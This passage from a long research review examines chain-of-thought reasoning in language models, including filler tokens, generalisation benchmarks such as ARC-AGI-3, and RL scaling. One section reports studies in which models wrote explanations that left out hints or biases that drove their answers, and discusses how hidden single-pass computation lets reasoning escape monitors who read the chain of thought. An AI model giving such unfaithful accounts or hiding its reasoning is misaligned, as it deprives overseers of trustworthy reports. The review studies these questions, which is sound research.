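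*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general construction. It proves that a transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates. For each gate, the transformer uses attention to fetch the two inputs from earlier in the text, computes the output and writes it as a token that later gates can use. The position encodings store the list of gates, so the theorem allows a different network for each input length, whereas real models use the same parameters for all lengths.

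Li and colleagues also explain why very short chains add little. Ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 sequences, so for an input about 1,000 tokens long, a wide, shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

### What training finds

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. For another set of 60 operations, a shallow network can in theory compute the combined result of a sequence of any length in one pass. He and colleagues trained networks on this task without written steps, but the networks scored only 25% on sequences of 128 operations because training never found the method.

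Current models are also far from the theoretical limits. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, which would be enough in principle for 2³⁰ (about a billion) swaps, even if each round of pairing took two layers. A lack of depth therefore doesn't explain it when a large model fails to follow a handful of swaps without writing.

He and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object's starting orientation and a series of rotations, and listed the result of every rotation from every orientation. The model had to name the final orientation from 60 possibilities. With a full chain of thought, the largest model got 62% right after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without one, no model scored above 3%, even on the sets of operations for which a single pass is enough in theory.

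They present this as confirmation of their theorems, and it is consistent with them. But a theorem that one pass must fail on long sequences can't explain why Qwen3 failed on a sequence of four, when a two-layer network can learn to handle eight. The comparison isn't quite fair to Qwen3, which had to look up the rotations in its prompt, while the small networks had learned theirs in training. Still, large models seem to need written steps on much shorter sequences than the theorems imply.

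Written steps also make training easier, since they show the network how to reach the answer. Li and colleagues controlled for this by training some networks to predict the intermediate results as well as the answer, without letting them read those results back. On rearrangements of five objects, these networks still mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing among five numbers, while networks that could read their steps back solved the task. So training on the intermediate results was not enough, and the networks needed to reuse what they had written.

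### Answers without written steps

Researchers measure what a model can do without a chain of thought by making it answer immediately. Some add filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The dots carry no information, but they give the network more positions to compute with. They can't add depth, because the network's computation at one dot doesn't change the text it receives at the next.

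Filler did not help the language models of a few years ago, either in Wei and colleagues' test with dots or in Tamera Lanham and colleagues' 2023 tests of commercial models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes later cases in which it did help. In 2024 other researchers got small transformers to use filler, but only by training them specially for it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt then found that recent Gemini and Claude models benefited without such training. On questions that require chaining three facts, counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34%.

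Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two models whose internal states outsiders can inspect, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. One task was to solve a short system of equations, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" (The answer is 164.) DeepSeek V3 got 31% of these right when it answered at once and 61% with filler. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", filler raised its score from 54% to about 72%. When it had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, its score rose only from 21% to 24%.

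They then looked inside the network and could read off intermediate values, such as the 81 in the example above, at the positions of the dots. To check that the model used these values, they replaced the dots' stored internal state with the state from a different question. In the equations task this changed the answer 35% of the time, and in 6% of cases the model gave the answer to the question the state came from. The values appeared in the same order, from lower to higher layers, as when the model answered without filler. When the model wrote real steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to spread an ordinary single pass over more positions instead of replacing a chain of thought.

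The benefit of filler depends on the type of filler, the model and the task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a multiplication test in which filler made of ordinary words, such as animal or fruit names, cut accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero. Where the model solved none of the problems without filler, adding it did not help. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled sequences helped less than dots or counting. They also found that another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained slightly from filler on one task and not at all on addition.

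Theory suggests that some problems will always need real steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, in a simplified transformer whose attention picks out a single position. It proves that a written chain needs about as many steps as the string has symbols, but that a chain made only of dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the string's length. Li and colleagues found that a single layer could learn parity at the lengths they tested, so parity is a poor guide to real transformers. The cup problem is a better example, because filler leaves a model of any fixed depth within TC⁰.

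### The contribution of pre-training

Models have become better at answering in a single pass, although the evidence is patchy. In 2021 the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.9% on MATH when it answered directly. He et al. made four recent reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, answer without their chains of thought. The models scored between 13% and 33% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the same test, and the largest did best. So a model the size of GPT-2 now does roughly twice as well or better without written steps.

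Several things could explain that gain. Developers now train on far more text, some of which may contain the test problems. The recent models also learned from long chains of thought after pre-training, which may have improved their immediate answers. But DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had no RL training for chain of thought, so what they can do in one pass, including their use of filler, must come mostly from pre-training.

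On MATH-500, the chain of thought added between 52 and 60 points for all four reasoning models, with no clear trend by size. The larger models scored higher overall because they solved more problems in a single pass. Size may still affect how much a chain helps, since a model that already gets a third of the problems right without one has less room to improve. Qwen3-32B solved none of the harder AIME problems in a single pass, so its whole score there came from its chain of thought.

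That score depends on pre-training as well as test-time compute, because pre-training largely determines how much each pass in the chain can do and how often it goes wrong.

### Where written steps help

If written steps provide serial computation, they should help most with problems that have to be solved one stage at a time. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined published results with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought gave large gains on mathematics and logic and much smaller gains on other tasks. On MMLU it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

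Most of the benefit of written steps came from carrying out symbolic operations more accurately, and a dedicated solver program did this even better. Supporters of neurosymbolic systems can reasonably cite this result, but the models tested were prompted to reason, not trained to do so with reinforcement learning.

*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a newer comparison, suggests a wider benefit. It tested nine conventional and reasoning models on mathematics, science, calendar planning, navigation and spatial reasoning, among other tasks, and found that all the tasks could benefit from step-by-step work. These tasks were complex, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier finding about simple factual questions. Calendar planning involves no equations, but written steps probably help there because each choice limits the next. The number of dependent steps in a task may predict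 the benefit better than whether the task looks like mathematics.

### Are the steps decoration?

Some critics accept that written steps raise scores but deny that the steps are reasoning. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that chain of thought constrains a model to imitate the form of reasoning it saw in pre-training. Some evidence supports this view. Li and colleagues note that prompts with incorrect worked examples can still improve a model's answers, so models seem to use the examples' format more than their logic.

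But those errors were in the prompt, not in the steps the model then wrote. Imitation can also involve computation. Even a model that has only learned to imitate records of the cup game must look up the swap to write the correct cup on each line.

A more direct test is to let a model finish its chain of thought, alter the chain and then make the model answer immediately. He and colleagues did this in several ways:

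- Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500. For Qwen3-32B it cost 82 points on the 2024 AIME and 69 on the 2025 one.
- Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points.
- Shuffling the individual tokens did as much damage as deleting the chain, although the answer was still somewhere in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains.
- Cutting the chain short gave intermediate results. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-32B scored 13% with the first quarter of its chain, 33% with half and 60% with three quarters.

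A finished chain of thought usually states the answer, so even when its sentences are shuffled, the model only has to find that sentence and copy it. The shuffling result is therefore weak evidence that the written steps are decorative. Deleting the chain is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model needs the steps, because it removes the stated answer too.

The shortened chains are more informative, because they show that the model found the answer as it wrote the steps. At each cut, its accuracy was close to the share of problems whose answer had already appeared in the remaining part of the chain (16%, 38% and 68%). If the model had known the answer from the start, it would have done nearly as well with a quarter of the chain as with all of it. The pattern was the same in models given further RL, whether they were rewarded for correct answers or at random.

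The claim that the steps are decoration is therefore wrong for hard mathematics, but it may well be right for questions that a model can answer in one pass, as the MMLU results suggest. These experiments also don't show that every sentence is useful, and a long chain may contain a lot of padding.

### Do the steps report how the model reached its answer?

A chain of thought can produce the answer and still misrepresent how the model reached it. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that points to one of the answer options. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

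Brauer and colleagues summarise several studies which found that a model's written steps often do not reflect how it reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models wrote plausible explanations that left out the bias the researchers had planted. Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025. When these models used a hint, in many settings they disclosed it less than 20% of the time.

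This result is compatible with the shortened chains because the two experiments involve different kinds of task. The model can copy a hint in one pass, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. Working through an AIME problem takes many passes, and the intermediate results have to appear in the text in some form. But the theorems of He and colleagues require only that the text carry the information from one pass to the next, not that a person could understand it.

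The dispute about scaling mainly concerns whether the steps cause the answer, since a model's explanation can be misleading even when its ability has really improved. People who want to supervise models by reading their reasoning care more about whether the explanation is true. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model struggles to hide its reasoning from such a reader when it can't do the task without a chain of thought. As models learn to do more in a single pass, that protection will apply to fewer tasks. Reading models' internal states may partly make up for the loss. Brauer and colleagues used a second language model to interpret what they extracted from the dots and recovered 82% to 94% of the hidden intermediate values, though only on simple tasks where each value was a number or a name.

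## Whether reasoning models cope with unfamiliar problems

Writing out steps gives a model more computation, but this helps only if the model produces the right steps. The critics' strongest remaining claim is that models do so reliably only on problems close to their training data. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus dates his own version of this argument to 1998.

Researchers have tested this in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some make a familiar problem longer, while others present a new kind of problem, such as a game the model hasn't seen. A model that can add ten numbers but not 500 has trouble carrying out a procedure it knows. Marcus's claim covers both kinds of test, but only the second shows whether a model can work out what to do when it has no procedure to follow.

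### Multiplication, kiwis and disguised blocks

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues studied compositional tasks, where the answer depends on combining many smaller results. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on a large set of multiplications, it was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training instead of learning a procedure. However, the study did not test reasoning models, and part of its argument, that errors compound, has the same weaknesses as LeCun's formula.

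In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used templates to vary the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, though the strongest lost little. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 for o1-preview. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

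School problems rarely mention a fact that doesn't matter, so a reader could reasonably assume that the detail about the small kiwis mattered. That excuses some of the mistakes, but a system that understood the question would still count the small kiwis. The reasoning model made this mistake less often than most of the others.

Kambhampati's group tested language models' planning by asking them to rearrange stacks of blocks. A disguised version of the test replaces the usual words with misleading ones, so that picking up a block, for example, becomes "attack". The logic is identical, and a conventional planning program solves both versions equally well. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. No earlier language model had reached 5% on the disguised problems. o1-preview solved about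 24% of larger ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps.

Both sides can use these numbers. o1-preview scored 45 points lower when the vocabulary changed, so it still relied heavily on familiar wording. But it relied on familiar wording much less than earlier models, which is hard to explain if RL training only taught it to imitate the style of reasoning. Kambhampati later told Marcus that reasoning models don't reliably learn any single algorithm, but that this was "not a complete deal killer on their use".

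Researchers usually can't find out what data a commercial model was trained on. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training small models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters, such as moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The models wrote correct steps for puzzles like those in their training, but failed when the researchers combined the operations in new ways or changed the length or format of the prompt. Sometimes the models wrote plausible steps that led to a wrong answer.

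This experiment clearly shows that a chain of thought can be imitation. It is weaker evidence about large models, because these networks were trained only on letter puzzles. Branwen argued that varied training data pushes a network towards general procedures, and an experiment without that variety can't test that claim.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) tested larger models on problems about finding connections in a network of points, which the researchers could make much more complex than those in existing benchmarks. Reasoning models did well up to a certain complexity, and then their accuracy dropped abruptly. The researchers also estimated the complexity of real collections of data and proofs. Most cases fell within the range the models could handle, but a minority lay far beyond it, so a model can seem dependable in everyday use and still fail badly on rare hard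 cases.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with its base model, V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for Claude and the DeepSeek models. A simulator checked every move.

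In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard solution has three parts:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks on top of it.

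If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2^n − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, seven take 127, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. At seven disks its accuracy was below 80%, as Marcus reads the charts, and at eight it was close to zero. R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. The models without reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed sooner as the puzzles grew. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

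Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt as a short program, and the models did no better. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble both finding a procedure and carrying one out. Marcus went further and wrote that if a costly AI system can't solve a puzzle that an AI program solved in 1957, the chance of such models reaching AGI is "truly remote".

### Which criticisms of the Apple paper hold

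One objection was that the token limit left the models too little room to answer. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the language model Claude Opus largely wrote, estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, a 12-disk solution (about 41,000 tokens) fits within the limit, but a 13-disk solution (about 82,000) does not. The objection is right about the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from their revised paper. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse.

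Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some of the incomplete answers, but not the wrong moves, which the simulator typically found after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. A model that stops early should still get the moves up to that point right.

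Another explanation is that small errors accumulated. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would finish a 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time. They are right that Shojaee and colleagues should have compared their results with such a baseline. But the collapse is steeper than a constant error rate would produce. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so a constant error rate would roughly square the chance of success. If Claude solved 75% of the seven-disk puzzles, it should have solved about 56% of the eight-disk ones, but it solved almost none. Shojaee and colleagues also had R1 always pick the most likely token, to rule out unlucky random choices, and it collapsed at about the same point.

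The most embarrassing error was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted every attempt at these unsolvable versions as a failure. The criticism is correct, and the revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs.

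The main result for this puzzle still holds, because the models failed even with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Khan and colleagues' own test supports it. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed on a solvable puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three, and its answers in some attempts confidently described such puzzles as "logically impossible".

The criticism of the ban on tools is the hardest to assess. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Khan and colleagues let o4-mini write and run Python code on a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. After its first method failed in its own simulation, o4-mini switched to another and solved the puzzle. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had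 the same tools but submitted an invalid solution.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. This answers Lawsen well, because the Hanoi program appears in many textbooks. It is less convincing against Khan and colleagues, because o4-mini found a fault in its own plan and replaced it, though this was a single case. Whether to allow tools depends on whether the question is what an AI system can do or what a chain of thought can do alone.

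The critics could also have questioned the test that included the solution method in the prompt. The textbook Hanoi method was probably already familiar to the models, so supplying it added little information. Shojaee and colleagues addressed this by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. But the method they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries possible moves and backs up from dead ends, without specifying which move comes next. The repeat is therefore weak evidence that models can't follow instructions.

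Many people would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves. Marcus concedes this but says that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable standard for a machine, but it is different from reasoning as well as a person.

The paper still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in text. This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems, because the Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar puzzles. The comparison between puzzles is more relevant. Claude could complete 31 moves of Hanoi but not 11 of River Crossing, and the researchers suspect that the web has fewer examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. They may be right, but River Crossing also requires a choice at each step, while Hanoi has a simple rule for every move.

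### Larger models fail later

If these failures marked a fixed limit, a larger model should fail at about the same point. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, compared five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters from one DeepSeek family. The models added lists of up to 500 numbers, checked whether brackets matched, decided whether a string had an even number of ones, and found the item at a given place in a list. For every model, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problem grew, towards a floor:

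p(n) = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the problem size, and ν is the size at which the part of the score above the floor has shrunk to 37% of its starting value. The value of ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, so a model with 47 times the parameters could handle lists about 14 times as long.

Larger models raise the limit, but it grows more slowly than model size. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6, so a list twice as long required a model about 2.7 times as large. The larger models also needed about as many tokens as the smaller ones to solve a problem of the same size. Laber and colleagues think this may limit what size alone can achieve.

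R1's large lead over DeepSeek-V3 on Sinha and colleagues' adding task suggests that newer training methods can raise the limit faster than increasing model size does. But all of these tasks are longer versions of familiar ones, so the results show only that models have become better at carrying out procedures they have already learned.

### Three versions of ARC

Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, test the other ability, since each puzzle has its own rule. In December 2024 o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, scored 75.7% on a set of hidden puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet took this as a sign that o3 was more than a language model. In March 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles, on which o3 scored only a few percent. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90% on both versions, according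 to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Humans had solved all 135 games, but no leading model scored as high as 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports.

The scoring makes this gap look wider than it is. To score a model on a level, the human baseline number of actions is divided by the model's number, and the result is squared. A model that finishes a level in 100 actions therefore scores 1% if the human baseline is 10. At launch the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary person doesn't score 100% either. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

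Even so, the early models did badly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's examination of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Frogger, because of a slight resemblance. GPT-5.5 wasted its moves in one game on the theory that it might be Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 identified the actions that turned a bucket and poured paint, but never worked out that it had to aim the bucket before pouring. The models fell back on their training data when they met something new, as Marcus's argument predicts.

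Scores then rose very quickly. These are results on ARC Prize's standard harness:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The first model in the table was tested at the launch in March and the last in September.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

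ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for the same model. The scores differ because the harnesses retain different information between actions. A game can take hundreds of actions, and the model may reason at length before each one. The standard harness retains only the notes the model writes. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condense the record when it grows too long.

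OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

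Astra's other scores suggest that memory matters more than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 for the whole test instead of $26,000. On the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, perhaps because extra reasoning let the model reconstruct information it had lost.

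A harness can make a score meaningless by giving the model people's understanding of a game. In one such case, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rules out harnesses like that but accepts general settings "available to all API users", meaning anyone who pays to use the model through its programming interface. By this rule the 99.9% is a fair result, since keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games.

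It is still wrong to compare 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the two models used different harnesses. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The standard setup may also have held back other models. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its harness, though this is the company's claim about its own product.

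The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it gives them all the same simple setup. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people use Astra, and arguably to how the human testers played, since they kept their memories from one move to the next.

### What the ARC results imply

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation and a step change in what leading models can do. It had expected models to need far more trial and error than people even after they learned to finish the games. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This partly answers Chollet's old complaint that models show skill without learning efficiently, although the comparison covers only actions, not the computation behind them.

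ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, which Astra did not fully do. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real-world problems lack. A model that learns an unfamiliar game quickly might still do badly at choosing a research question, where nobody can tell it whether it has succeeded.

Marcus has long said that AI needs explicit symbols to handle new cases. Astra used such symbols in its notes, but nobody had built them in. It invented a compact notation for the games' objects, positions and planned moves, and ARC Prize compares the result to a small symbolic model of each world.

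This evidence suggests that the range of unfamiliar problems models can handle is not fixed. Models took five years to beat the first ARC test, little more than a year to beat the second and about six months to beat the third. They also improved on disguised planning problems and on long procedures. Astra learned hidden games in fewer moves than most people, which it could not have done if training on text and RL left models unable to handle anything new.

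But reasoning models still fail on some unfamiliar problems, and the range they can solve may be growing partly because developers add new kinds of problem to the training data. ARC Prize kept its test games hidden, but from March onwards every developer knew the format and could practise on 25 public games. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from such practice and how much from a general ability to learn.

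The best evidence about unfamiliar problems is therefore a model's score on a new kind of test the day it appears, before anyone can prepare for it. The critics have done well by this measure, since leading models scored close to zero when ARC-AGI-3 came out. The harness and the squared scoring lowered those scores, but they don't explain why models mistook new games for Breakout. ARC Prize is planning its next generation of tests. If Astra's successors do well on those tests the day they appear, with their reasoning preserved between actions, it will be hard to argue that models reason well only near their training data.

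## Returns to longer thinking and to reinforcement learning

GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort. Longer thinking can help, but its value depends on how much extra computation each gain requires and how soon the gains run out. The same is true of reinforcement learning, which taught models to use long chains of thought.

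### Three ways to spend test-time compute

A model can write one longer chain of thought, in which later tokens build on or correct earlier ones. It can write many separate answers to the same question, from which a vote or a checking program selects one. Or it can be part of a search, in which software uses the model to generate several possible next steps, scores the unfinished solutions and extends only the most promising. Developers can combine these methods. Laber and colleagues describe the choice between one long chain and several shorter ones as actively debated.

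OpenAI's o1 does some of its searching inside its chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to recognise its mistakes and try a different approach when the current one isn't working. The explainer *o1 a technical primer* calls this implicit search because the model does it without a separate search algorithm.

Sampling many answers is the easiest method to analyse. Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if its attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k answers is right is therefore:

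1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.01, the chance that at least one answer is right is 63% for 100 answers and over 99% for 500. But someone still has to pick out the right one. A set of 100 contains one right answer on average, so picking at random succeeds 1% of the time, as often as a single attempt. Choosing the most common answer fails if a wrong answer appears more often than the right one. Solving the full 63% of problems requires a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies proofs.

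The checker also has to be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If p is 0.01, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong, and sampling more answers doesn't change that proportion.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured both halves of the problem with up to 10,000 answers per question. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system limited to one attempt fixed 43%. The projects' own test suites checked the fixes, although 11.3% of the bugs had tests that gave inconsistent results.

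Without an automatic checker, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappeared. On 128 problems from MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave at least one right answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues used a vote or a reward model (a second network trained to score answers) to pick out the right answers, their best result over the same range rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model may also have reached some of its right answers by chance, since many maths problems have short numerical answers. But when the researchers read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on easier school problems, over 90% of the reasoning was sound.

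Their results also show why these curves look straight on a logarithmic axis. If every SWE-bench bug had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed, 30 attempts would have fixed over 99% of them. But some bugs are easy, and others need thousands of attempts or can't be fixed at all. When difficulty varies this widely, each tenfold increase in attempts fixes another batch of harder bugs and raises the score by a similar amount.

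Extra attempts can also make up for a smaller model. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that smaller models with more test-time compute could outperform larger ones. Brown and colleagues found the same on MATH when they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. With the same amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model always solved more problems than the 70-billion-parameter one. On competitive programming problems, however, the larger model was almost always the better choice.

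### The two o1 charts

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 with two scatter plots of the share of AIME problems it solved in a single attempt, one against RL compute and the other against test-time compute. In both plots, the points rise along a roughly straight line, and the compute axis is logarithmic and has no numbers. A reader commenting on *o1 a technical primer* warns that the two axes probably cover very different absolute amounts of compute, since a company can spend tens of millions of dollars on training but not on each answer.

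OpenAI also reported how much o1 gained from sampling more answers. On the 2024 AIME, with one answer per problem, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. A vote among 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The scoring function may be better than a vote at picking correct answers, but it also had far more answers to choose from.

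Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that brute force produces straight lines too. Brown and colleagues' curves, which come from repeated attempts, look straight between about 20% and 80%. Better evidence of progress would be a steeper line or a higher ceiling, or at least results for the old and new models at the same cost.

Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any answer was right, whereas OpenAI counted only the single answer that o1 gave. More computation made o1's own final answer more reliable, without anyone having to pick the right answer from many.

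### How Ord reached 10,000

In November 2025 Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the slopes of the two o1 charts. Each covers about a hundredfold increase in compute, or two tenfold increases:

- Test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase.
- RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

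The RL line is about half as steep as the line for test-time compute, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% took two tenfold increases in test-time compute and should take about four with RL, a factor of 10,000. At the unrounded slope of 16.5 points per tenfold increase, the figure is 3.6, or a factor of about 4,300. Matching the gain from x times more test-time compute takes about x² times more RL compute.

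Ord checked the estimate against later models. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows the score on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 15.5 points for each. With about ten times o1's RL compute, o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, close to the 3.2-fold reduction (the square root of ten) that the rule predicts. Ord found a similar reduction between o3 and GPT-5. That would support the rule if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but he inferred that figure from the pattern he was testing.

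Ord attributes the poor returns partly to how little a model learns from each attempt in RL. Pre-training gives the model feedback on every token, while RL may give it only one mark, right or wrong, for a chain of thousands of tokens. He estimates that the model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute in RL as in pre-training.

RL was still worth scaling at first because developers had used so little of it that a large increase added little to total training compute. If pre-training takes 1 unit of compute and RL takes 0.01, increasing RL tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10, or 9%. Once RL also takes 1 unit, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, a factor of 5.5. Ord took a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as a sign that xAI had reached this point. He expected the other leading companies to reach it soon, after perhaps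 another jump or two in reasoning ability.

He also estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match a step such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times more pre-training compute. He put the equivalent increase in test-time compute at 1,000 times, and squaring that gives a millionfold increase in RL compute. This figure is much less certain than the 10,000, because it depends on two rough exchange rates whose errors multiply. Aschenbrenner used an exchange rate from Hex, about 16 times more test-time compute for every tenfold increase in training compute. With that rate, the same calculation gives an increase of about 65,000 times.

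### Epoch AI's objections

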